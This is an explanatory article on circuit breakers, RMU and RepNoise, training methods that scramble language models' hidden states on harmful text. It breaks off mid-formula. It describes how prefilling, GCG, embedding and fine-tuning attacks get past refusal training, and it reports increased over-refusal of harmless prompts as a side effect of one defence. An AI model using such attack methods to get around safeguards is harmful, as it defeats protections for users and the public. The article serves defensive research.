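# Representation corruption training: teaching language models to scramble their hidden states on harmful inputs

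## Hidden states, refusals and what an attacker can reach

Representation corruption training is a family of methods for making language models harder to misuse. A developer takes a finished model and trains it a little further on harmful and ordinary text. The training changes the model's internal vectors on harmful text until they are useless for continuing it, while keeping the vectors on ordinary text as they were. The best-known version, circuit breakers, dates from June 2024, and two related methods, RMU and RepNoise, came out earlier that year. All three address a weakness in refusal training, the ordinary safety training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A model that declines a request can usually still write the answer, and people keep finding inputs, known as jailbreaks, that make it do so.

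### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "Data visualization empowers" as an example. The software first splits this phrase into the tokens "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its input embedding, from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary.

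The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token on its own. Each step computes a vector and adds it to the one it received, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. The running total for one token after a given layer is a hidden state, which papers also call a representation, a latent state or an activation.

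A language model computes many hidden states, even for a short input. The smallest Llama 3 model, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If it split the phrase into the same four tokens, it would compute 128 hidden states, or about half a million numbers, before producing a new word.

The next token comes from just one of these hidden states, that of the last token ("powers") after the last layer. The model multiplies it by a large matrix to get a score for each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the process again. Later layers receive only the hidden states that earlier layers pass on, not the text. Because the model's output goes back in as input, the first words of an answer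 strongly influence the rest.

### Why refusals fail

That influence makes refusal training work, but also makes it fragile. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, which began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%. So safety training can look successful while doing little more than making a stock opening likely. The researchers also compared the two models' next-token probabilities throughout harmful answers and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

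A plausible explanation is that refusal training leaves the model's behaviour in the middle of a harmful answer mostly unchanged. People almost never write training examples that begin to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only answers that the model itself generates, so once those all open with a refusal, there is no harmful text left to penalise.

An attacker can therefore write the first few tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. In the same study, this raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. Further training also works, and six steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the model much about these subjects, so the model probably already had the ability to answer.

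Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. As recently as October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) described shallow safety training as a known property of current models. But training can make safety less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did at tokens 20 to 100 of the answer.

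Zhang and colleagues also inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the models' answers and read the hidden states at that point. A simple classifier could use these states to tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was clearly less accurate on the hidden states at the last token the model had written. So even when a model has stopped refusing, its hidden states can still be used to detect that its answer is harmful.

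### Corrupting the states instead

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its harmful hidden states intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method, circuit breakers, corrupts the states themselves.

Suppose a jailbreak works and the model starts on a harmful answer. Normally the hidden states at layer 10, for example, contain what later layers need to find a sensible next word. After representation corruption training, the later layers can no longer use those states, so the answer breaks down. In theory this happens whichever jailbreak prompt was used, because the training corrupts the states the model needs to produce the harmful answer.

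Circuit breaker training changes the model's weights, and the changed weights process every input, harmful or not. Despite the name, it adds no separate switch that detects harmful inputs. Whether a text's hidden states are scrambled depends on how closely they resemble those of the harmful texts used in training.

Zou and colleagues claim that their method is "attack-agnostic", adds no computation when the model runs, and lowers scores on their capability tests by less than 1%. These claims need testing, and they are not equally secure. The second is close to true by construction, since the model keeps the same layers and dimensions. Whether the method preserves ordinary use depends on what one measures, because a test of general knowledge will not detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

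The boldest claim is that the defence works regardless of the attack. Training can only cover a sample of harmful text, and an attacker may find an input that reaches a harmful answer through hidden states unlike any in the sample. Testing against a fixed list of old jailbreaks cannot rule this out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a convincing test needs adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence. The paper attacks 12 defences, including circuit breakers.

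### Distances, angles and adapters

To train a model to move its hidden states, a developer needs to measure how far they move. Two measures are common, and two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how they work.

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. From (3, 4) to (6, 8) it is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two lengths:

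cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the cosine similarity is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, so the two vectors point the same way. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so they are orthogonal, or at right angles. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree, since (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way but are a distance of 5 apart. Circuit breakers use both measures, pushing cosine similarity towards zero on harmful text and keeping Euclidean distance small on ordinary text.

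Zou and colleagues also avoid retraining all the weights. They use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weight matrix alone and add a small correction to its output. In the simplest case the correction consists of two vectors, one that reads the incoming state and one that writes a change. Take a weight matrix that passes every state through as it is, a reading vector (1, 0) and a writing vector (−1, −1). The adapter multiplies the state by the reading vector and adds that many copies of the writing vector:

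- The state (1, 0) gives 1, so the output is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1), orthogonal to where it started.
- The state (0, 1) gives 0, so nothing changes.

In this example, a correction made of four numbers scrambles one state and leaves another intact. Harmful and ordinary states are less neatly separated in a real model, so training has to search for a correction that scrambles the harmful ones and preserves the ordinary ones reasonably well. A full-size matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds nearly 17 million numbers, while one pair of vectors holds only 8,192. Real adapters use several pairs, and the number of pairs is the adapter's rank. After training, the developer can add the correction to the original matrix, so the model runs as fast as before.

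### Four levels of access

How well a defence holds depends on what the attacker can alter. When a model is offered through a chat site or a paid programming interface, the provider runs it on its own machines and users send it text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves.

| What the attacker alters | How an attack uses it | Behind an interface | Open-weight |
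|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Rewords the request or adds to it | Yes | Yes |
| Input embeddings | Feeds the first layer vectors that match no real token | No | Yes |
| Hidden states during a run | Adds or removes a direction linked to refusal | No | Yes |
| Weights | Trains the safeguards away | Only through a fine-tuning service | Yes |

An attacker who can set Llama 3's embeddings directly has far more freedom than one who types text, because each position can hold any point in a 4,096-dimensional space rather than one of 128,000 tokens. Zou and colleagues call the attacker with embedding access unrealistically strong and include it in their tests as a stand-in for the worst case.

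Some attacks don't fit a single row of the table. Prefilling uses only text, but the attacker must control the start of the model's answer. That is always possible with an open-weight model, and some providers have allowed it too, as Anthropic did for Claude in 2024. Fine-tuning services are also an in-between case. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's to produce a deliberately misaligned GPT model without having its weights. People who run a model on their own machines can also switch off any filters around it, which leaves only the model's own training as protection. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) got harmful answers with prefilling from all 50 open-weight models they tested.

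Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the weights and can inspect everything inside the model, from black-box attackers, who see only the output text, sometimes with its probabilities. A white-box attacker may still attack with plain text. The widely used GCG attack calculates from the weights which tokens to add to a request, producing a string that anyone can paste into a chat window. Some strings found on an open model also work on a closed one.

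### Counting successful attacks

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Many of the figures in this field come from HarmBench, a public test that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images, on subjects from cybercrime to chemical weapons to harassment. A test has three steps. The attack turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the model answers them, and an automatic judge marks each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of the marks:

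ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(answer to prompt i, behaviour)

Here N is the number of prompts and c is the judge. For most behaviours the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for this purpose. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if the content is wrong, so faulty malware code still scores 1. This rule is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill, but it also means that a high success rate does not show that the answers would help a criminal.

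Seemingly minor choices can substantially change the measured attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length alone could shift it by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. The rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions in current use: averaging over all attempts, counting a request as broken if any attempt works, and counting it as broken if any of several versions of the attack works. If one attempt in ten succeeds on a request, that request scores 10% under the first convention and 100% under the second.

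*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared HarmBench's judge with human labels on 596 answers. The judge flagged 97.4% of the answers that people considered harmful, but people considered only 83.5% of the answers it flagged harmful. Gao suggests multiplying reported attack success rates by 0.835, which would lower a rate of 40% to about 33%. General chat models did far worse as judges, catching between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. This is a small study by one author, who did not tune the instructions given to the chat models.

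HarmBench's judge did worse in a larger study. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the output of models under attack and found that four automatic judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. But reported success rates are based on such answers, and attacks that make thousands of attempts have many chances to produce a harmless answer that the judge marks as harmful.

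Errors of this kind can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. Models with corrupted hidden states may be especially hard to score, because their answers can start out harmful and then turn into gibberish, and judges aren't usually trained on such text. Zou and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts by hand, as did Nasr and colleagues when they attacked the method.

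## The first methods, early 2024: a random target or noise

Researchers first corrupted hidden states deliberately for unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, and most early methods erased particular records or facts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove whole areas of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They reasoned that a jailbreak can get a model past its refusal but can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. Andy Zou and Long Phan, who led the circuit breaker paper three months later, were among the co-authors.

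### A test for hazardous knowledge

Testing whether unlearning works requires a measure of what the model still knows. One such measure is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced the first release in March 2024, which had 4,157 questions.

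The questions are a proxy for the most dangerous knowledge, because a public list of questions about the most dangerous steps would itself be useful to an attacker. They cover knowledge that comes before those steps, lies close to them or forms one component of them. Experts removed any questions they considered sensitive, including 122 on biology that Li and colleagues kept private and used as a check. The open model Zephyr-7B had similar accuracy on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology. Li and colleagues had no such check for computer security.

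A model that has lost the knowledge will score about 25% on multiple-choice questions, but so will a model that still has the knowledge and breaks down whenever it reads a question on the subject. A method that scrambles hidden states on hazardous text could easily produce the second kind of model, so a low score does not show that the knowledge is gone.

### From a novice's direction to a random one

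The first release came with a method called CUT, which used a steering vector, a direction in the space of hidden states that researchers add or aim for to change a model's behaviour. CUT's direction was the difference between the model's states for a novice in the subject and its states for an expert. Training pushed the hidden states on hazardous text along this direction, as if to turn the model into a novice.

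CUT seems to have worked because it made the hidden states longer, which Li and colleagues found by varying the parts of the method. The direction made no real difference, since they got the same performance when they replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same length. The simplified method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), replaced CUT in the revised paper.

The paper reports only that longer hidden states in earlier layers seem to be hard for later layers to process. A plausible explanation is that transformers usually rescale a hidden state to a standard length before each step uses it. For example, suppose two tokens have the hidden states (1, 2) and (2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If training adds (60, 80) to both, they become (61, 82) and (62, 81), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.9999. Rescaling then shrinks the difference between them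 until it is tiny, so the later layers receive almost the same input for both tokens.

### The RMU objective

RMU starts by drawing a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training. A number c sets how long the target should be, so the target is c·u. The forget loss is the average squared distance between this target and the model's hidden states on hazardous text at one chosen layer:

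L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h_updated − c·u‖²

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, and a token in a hazardous text has the hidden state (1, 2). The target is (6, 8). The state is off by 5 in the first entry and 6 in the second, so the loss is 5² + 6² = 61. Moving the state a fifth of the way to the target would bring it to (2, 3.2) and reduce the loss to about 39. If training moves the state all the way to the target, its length grows from about 2.2 to 10. Every other token in the hazardous texts has the same target, so states that used to differ from word to word end up close together.

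Li and colleagues draw every entry of the random direction u between 0 and 1, so no entry is negative. In thousands of dimensions, any two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while two drawn without that restriction would be nearly orthogonal. Developers who run RMU with different random draws therefore push their models in broadly the same direction.

The retain loss limits the damage to harmless text by comparing the updated model with a frozen copy of the original:

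L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h_updated − h_frozen‖²

If training moves a harmless token's state from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), its retain loss is 0.25. The full objective is L_forget + α · L_retain, where α sets the weight on harmless text. With α = 100, that shift would add 25 to the total, a substantial penalty next to the forget loss of 61.

RMU computes both losses at a single layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. To remove knowledge of both biology and computer security, training alternates between the two subjects with each update.

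The developer does not train on the WMDP questions. For biology, the harmful set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of medical and biological research. For computer security, it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that another language model rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for practical detail on hacking. The question writers had used the same PubMed papers as sources, so the biology test shows that unlearning carries over from a text to questions about that text, which is easier than carrying over to a new source on the same subject.

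The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU did better when the retain set was clearly different from the harmful set, since similar texts could reteach the model what it was supposed to lose. Li and colleagues therefore didn't use the harmless texts on general biology and programming they had also collected, although these seem better suited to protecting nearby knowledge. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

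### What RMU removed

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models and compared accuracy before and after. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Two of these subjects, virology and computer security, are closely related to the removed material.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
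| WMDP computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

On WMDP biology, all three models' accuracy fell most of the way to the level of guessing. Older unlearning methods did far worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. The best of them, SCRUB, lowered biology accuracy only to 43.8%, and it cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU. RMU left Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the chemistry questions unchanged at 45.8%, so it did not simply make the model worse at all questions about weapons.

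The one-point drop in overall MMLU suggests little damage to distant subjects, but accuracy fell much more in subjects close to the harmful set. Zephyr-7B fell to the level of guessing in introductory virology, and Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security. Such losses barely change an average over 57 subjects, but a nurse or a network administrator using one of these models would notice them immediately. College biology fell less, from 68.1% to 63.2%, so the damage seems to shrink with distance from the harmful set.

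Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they used RMU to remove ordinary school subjects. Unlearning law lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on law from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics was more selective, lowering accuracy on economics from 60.2% to 27.3% and on econometrics by only about four percentage points. RMU's ability to remove a subject selectively evidently depends on how much that subject overlaps with others in the model's hidden states, which a developer can't choose.

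They then tested whether the knowledge was really gone. First, they trained probes (small classifiers) to pick the right answers to WMDP questions from an unlearned model's hidden states. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Second, they ran the GCG attack on Yi-34B with two prompts. It broke the original model within 50 steps on both, but the model trained with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

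Neither test is strong. A linear probe can only detect information that is encoded linearly, and two prompts are too few to generalize from. GCG also searches for a string that makes particular opening words likely, which is a sensible way to defeat a refusal but was not designed to undo a shift in hidden states, as an adaptive attack would be.

In a third test, Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the computer security texts from the harmful set. This did restore its accuracy. Outside researchers later recovered RMU-suppressed knowledge in other ways. Li and colleagues had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before they put a model online. They left open-weight models to future work.

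### An attacker who holds the weights

Two months later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) took up that problem in *Representation Noising*. Their method, RepNoise, is for a developer who releases the weights of a safety-trained model and can protect it only once, before release, because they have no control over it afterward. The attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful questions with compliant answers until it answers such questions.

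No defence can make this impossible, because someone with enough data and computing power could train a harmful model from nothing. Rosati and colleagues therefore treat the defence as a matter of cost. They pick a measure of harmfulness and a threshold, and count an attack as successful when the model exceeds the threshold. A good defence makes the attacker spend more training steps than they can afford. An earlier paper by several of the same authors had set out four conditions for calling a model "immunized":

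- **Resistance:** an attacker needs as many training steps as possible to push the model over the threshold.
- **Stability:** the model performs about as well as before on harmless tasks.
- **Generalization:** the defence also works against harmful training examples that the developer did not have.
- **Trainability:** other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, about as quickly and as well as the original.

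Trainability matters because many people download open-weight models to adapt them. A model that nobody could fine-tune would be safe from this attack but not of much use to them. RMU was never meant to meet the first condition, and the RMU paper's own test shows that it doesn't.

### Stability, ascent and noise

RepNoise trains on pairs. Each pair has one harmful question with two answers, one compliant and one safe, which is usually a refusal. The main experiments used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a large public set of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm such as violent crime and animal abuse. The loss has three terms:

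L = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary training loss on the safe answers. It is low when the model gives each correct next token a high probability, so minimizing it keeps the model fluent and keeps it refusing harmful requests.

The ascent term is the same loss on the harmful answers, but with a minus sign, so training raises that loss. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If training pushes p from 0.5 down to 0.01, the loss rises from 0.7 to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit and could outweigh the other two terms, so Rosati and colleagues use its logarithm. They also compute it at every layer, by feeding each layer's vectors straight into the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores, so that training makes the harmful answer unlikely there too.

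The noise term pushes the model's internal vectors on harmful answers towards random noise from a standard bell curve. It needs a way to measure how far a collection of vectors is from looking like noise, and for this it uses the maximum mean discrepancy. One chooses a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and computes:

MMD² = average k within the states + average k within the noise − 2 × average k between states and noise

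As a one-dimensional example, let the noise sample be −1 and 1, and let k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). If the two harmful states are both 3, they are identical and far from the noise, and MMD² is about 1.43. If they are −1 and 1, they match the noise and MMD² is 0. RepNoise therefore spreads harmful states out, unlike RMU, which draws them all to one point.

The two answers in a pair follow the same question. RepNoise leaves that question's tokens out of the noise and ascent terms because the model must still be able to read a harmful question to refuse it. In the paper's experiments, the defence was unreliable without this step, and much weaker without the layer-by-layer ascent term. The noise term applies to each layer's output before the model adds it to the running total, which worked best of the positions tested. After the addition, the vectors at neighbouring layers are so similar that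 the term would have little layer-specific information to act on.

### The information argument

Rosati and colleagues justify the noise term with mutual information, which measures how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model has read one of four equally likely harmful texts. If its hidden states reveal exactly which one, they carry 2 bits of information about the text. If they only narrow it down to two, they carry 1 bit. If the states look like the same random noise whichever text the model read, they carry none.

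A model's output depends on the text only through its hidden states, so by the data processing inequality, the output can't carry more information about the text than those states do. If a developer removes that information from the states, later layers can't recover it to produce a harmful answer, even if an attacker retrains them.

Gradient ascent (training with the ascent term) makes harmful answers unlikely, but a model can achieve that by changing how its last layers turn hidden states into words. The earlier states can still describe the harmful content in full, in which case an attacker has to repair only those layers.

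The paper also offers a theorem that a successful attack is least likely when the starting weights minimize the mutual information between harmful text and hidden states. The theorem builds on earlier work that treats fine-tuning as a random path through the space of possible weights and estimates the probability of reaching a given point. To get a usable formula, Rosati and colleagues drop the random terms and a term for how training paths spread out, and they call the result an approximation.

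The theorem is better read as motivation than as a guarantee, for two further reasons. First, the printed formula contains the factor exp(−[L(end) − L(start)]), where L is the loss on harmful text. Raising the starting loss makes this factor larger, which raises the probability of a successful attack, but the argument needs that probability to fall. Second, the theory requires every harmful text to produce the same distribution of states, but the training code only pools the states from a batch of texts and compares the pool with noise. A network could pass that comparison by giving each text its own fixed vector, as long as the vectors together looked like noise, and those vectors would still identify the texts.

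### Why the noise has to reach every layer

The evidence that RepNoise acts throughout the network is mostly experimental. Rosati and colleagues compared it with a version that has only the stability and ascent terms, which are computed at the output. In that version, the weights changed most in the last layers, and harmful words became unlikely only near the end of the network. With RepNoise, the changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

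They then repeated RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, the 32-layer safety-trained model that Qi and colleagues studied, and froze some of the layers so that the defence could not change them. Afterwards they fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmful examples and scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). With no layers frozen, the score was 0.12. Freezing layers 20 to 31 raised it only to 0.13, while freezing the middle layers raised it to 0.55. Freezing the first ten or so raised it to 0.73, practically the same as for an undefended model. A defence that doesn't change the early layers thus seems to leave the attacker most of what they need. However, freezing only the last layer gave 0.67, which doesn't fit with the small effect of freezing layers 20 to 31.

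This also suggests a reason why fine-tuning undid RMU so easily. RMU changes three layers, and all the others keep whatever they had.

Without the noise term in the loss, the score after a strong attack was 0.71, so noise is necessary. Surprisingly, noise without the ascent term made the model easier to corrupt. The score after a strong attack was 0.74, and even the weakest attack gave 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues suspect that noise alone strips out irrelevant detail, which can make a network learn faster.

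It is less certain that RepNoise removes information than that it resists attacks. The RepNoise paper tested for removal by training probes to tell harmful from harmless text using a model's hidden states. The probes were significantly less accurate on an early version of RepNoise than on the original model, but that version used a setting with which RepNoise later failed against a strong attack, scoring 0.65. On the version behind the main results, probe accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original, which could be due to chance. So the model that resisted fine-tuning had lost hardly any information that a probe could find. This doesn't refute the theory, since recognising that a text is harmful takes much less information than continuing it, but the reason for the method's success is still uncertain.

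### The fine-tuning tests

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and attacks of several strengths. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They then asked each model 300 new harmful questions. A classifier they had trained on BeaverTails estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The harmfulness score is the average of these probabilities, not an attack success rate.

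| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, low rate | 10,000, low rate | 10,000, middle rate | 10,000, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

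RepNoise was the only defence that held against every attack tested. More refusal training did not help, which fits the view that it leaves the underlying ability in place. Security Vectors did well against weak attacks, but it requires the defender to control the fine-tuning, so it would not help once the weights are public.

In a second experiment, the attack used 351 examples to train the model to continue text in a toxic way. The undefended model's toxicity scores rose to between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate, while those of the model defended with RepNoise stayed at 0.07 or less. RepNoise also gave low scores on Llama-2-13B-chat and four small Qwen models, after a separate search for good settings on each.

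A low score can mean that the model stopped working. Some of the defended Qwen models broke down during the attack and, when asked about stealing corn, produced broken sentences about corn, which the classifier rated harmless. This is still a good result for the defender, because the attacker ends up with a useless model. A high score, in turn, does not show that the answers would be useful to an attacker. A network with random weights, which had never learned any language, scored up to 0.86 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Its answers imitated the look of harmful ones but probably would not have helped anyone.

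The conditions also favoured the defence. In the main experiment, RepNoise trained on the same harmful examples that the attacker later used, but real developers won't know what attackers will train on. When Rosati and colleagues gave defender and attacker separate halves of a sample from BeaverTails, scores stayed at 0.12 or below. They stayed at 0.14 or below when the defence's training had excluded the attacker's category of harm, such as violence or privacy violations. The defence did generalize, but these tests all used one dataset, with one style of question and answers from one model.

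Attacks using a different dataset could break the defence. HEx-PHI is a collection of 330 harmful questions, similar in kind to those in BeaverTails. An attack with only 100 HEx-PHI examples raised a defended model's score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples produced a score of at most 0.06. When the defence also included the other 230 HEx-PHI questions, the score fell to 0.01. Defending with BeaverTails also gave little or no protection against training on toxic text. After the weakest such attack, the defended model scored 0.63, worse than the original model's 0.40. A developer would therefore have to collect examples of every kind of harm in roughly the form an attacker might use. Rosati and colleagues think defenders are unlikely to have examples that match so closely.

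### Ordinary use and further training

RepNoise barely lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model's MMLU score went from 0.46 to 0.45, and the largest drop on any test was two points, on school science questions. But the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests, as measured by XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about what a bomb is. The original model fully answered 88% of them and the defended one 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model mixed an answer with a refusal or a warning. Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small but significant, though a 17-point drop in full answers would not seem small to most users.

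To test trainability, they fine-tuned both models on five tasks that turn sentences into structured data, such as extracting the name, price range and rating from a description of a pub. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words overlap with a reference answer. On a set of video game descriptions, the original model improved from 0.19 to 0.83 and the defended one from 0.20 to 0.83. The results were equally close on the other four tasks. RepNoise clearly meets the trainability condition, at least for tasks unrelated to harm.

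Harmless fine-tuning could still weaken the defence. After training on one of the five tasks, a set of news texts in Dutch and English, a weak attack raised the defended model's score to 0.27. After training on three of the others, the score stayed near zero. Both models were also trained on 52,002 ordinary instructions, because fine-tuning of this kind can make a model less safe by accident. GPT-4 rated their answers for harm from 1 to 5. The original model's rating rose from 1.02 to 1.68 and the defended model's from 1.16 to 2.13. The paper counts this as a successful defence because 2.13 is still low, but the defended model was slightly worse than the original before this training and clearly worse after it.

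### Where the defence fails

Rosati and colleagues also tried stronger attacks than those in the main experiment, and some worked against RepNoise. With 10,000 examples and a higher learning rate, the harmfulness score reached 0.74. Going through the examples twice also succeeded at the high learning rate. One pass took 26 minutes on average, so these attacks need little extra time, and a defence meant to make attacks require much more time and compute has to do better. These tests also don't establish what a determined attacker could find, and others later tested RepNoise more severely.

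A more basic problem for developers is that the method is sensitive to small choices. With the chosen settings, the score after a strong attack was 0.12. It rose to 0.74 when the defence's learning rate was doubled, and to 0.78 with two passes through the defence data instead of one. It was 0.38 with ten times the chosen value of β and 0.75 with a tenth of it. The role of β is also unclear, because the main text attaches it to the ascent term and the pseudocode attaches it to the noise term.

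The results also depend heavily on chance. Training starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the order of the examples and other arbitrary details. The main results all use seed 42. With the same settings and a strong attack, seeds 7 and 17 gave scores of 0.75 and 0.77, so the defence failed in two runs out of three. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes seed 17 as especially robust, which conflicts with this result. The paper does not report averages over seeds because of this sensitivity. The scores of 0.12 and 0.13 therefore show what RepNoise can achieve in a good run, and a developer would need to test the finished model with attacks before relying on it.

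RepNoise also depends on earlier safety training. On the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has none, RepNoise lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08. But training on 10,000 harmful examples at the low learning rate then raised the score to 0.63, close to the undefended base model's 0.71.

RepNoise does little against jailbreaks. On 64 requests from HarmBench, the GCG attack succeeded 11% of the time against the original model and 5% against the defended one, a difference that could be due to chance. Three simpler attacks failed against both models, so they can't be used to judge the defence. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise should supplement defences against jailbreaks, not replace them.

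## Circuit breakers, June 2024: how the training works

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and the AI security company Gray Swan AI developed circuit breakers, which they first called "short circuiting". Zou and colleagues published the method in June 2024 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The main form of circuit breakers, representation rerouting, trains the model to make its hidden states on harmful text point at right angles to the originals. It doesn't set a specific target for them, whereas RMU trains them toward a fixed random vector and RepNoise toward random noise.

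Adversarial training, the earlier way to harden a model against jailbreaks, fine-tunes it on known attacks. Zou and colleagues argue that rerouting needs examples of harmful answers instead, because every successful jailbreak has to produce one. An attacker also has to keep the model generating that answer over many tokens, and the defence can interrupt it at any of them.

### One training step

Training uses two versions of the same model. One is frozen and supplies the original hidden states. The other starts out identical but has low-rank adapters, and training updates only those adapters. Because the original weights don't change, a developer can keep a single model in memory and switch the adapters off to get the frozen version.

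Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of texts from the harmful set and another from the retain set.
2. Run both batches through both versions and record the hidden states at the chosen layers.
3. Compute the rerouting loss on the harmful texts and the retain loss on the ordinary ones.
4. Multiply each loss by its current weight and add the two.
5. Adjust the adapters slightly to lower the total.

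The rerouting loss for one token at one layer is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h_original, h_trained))

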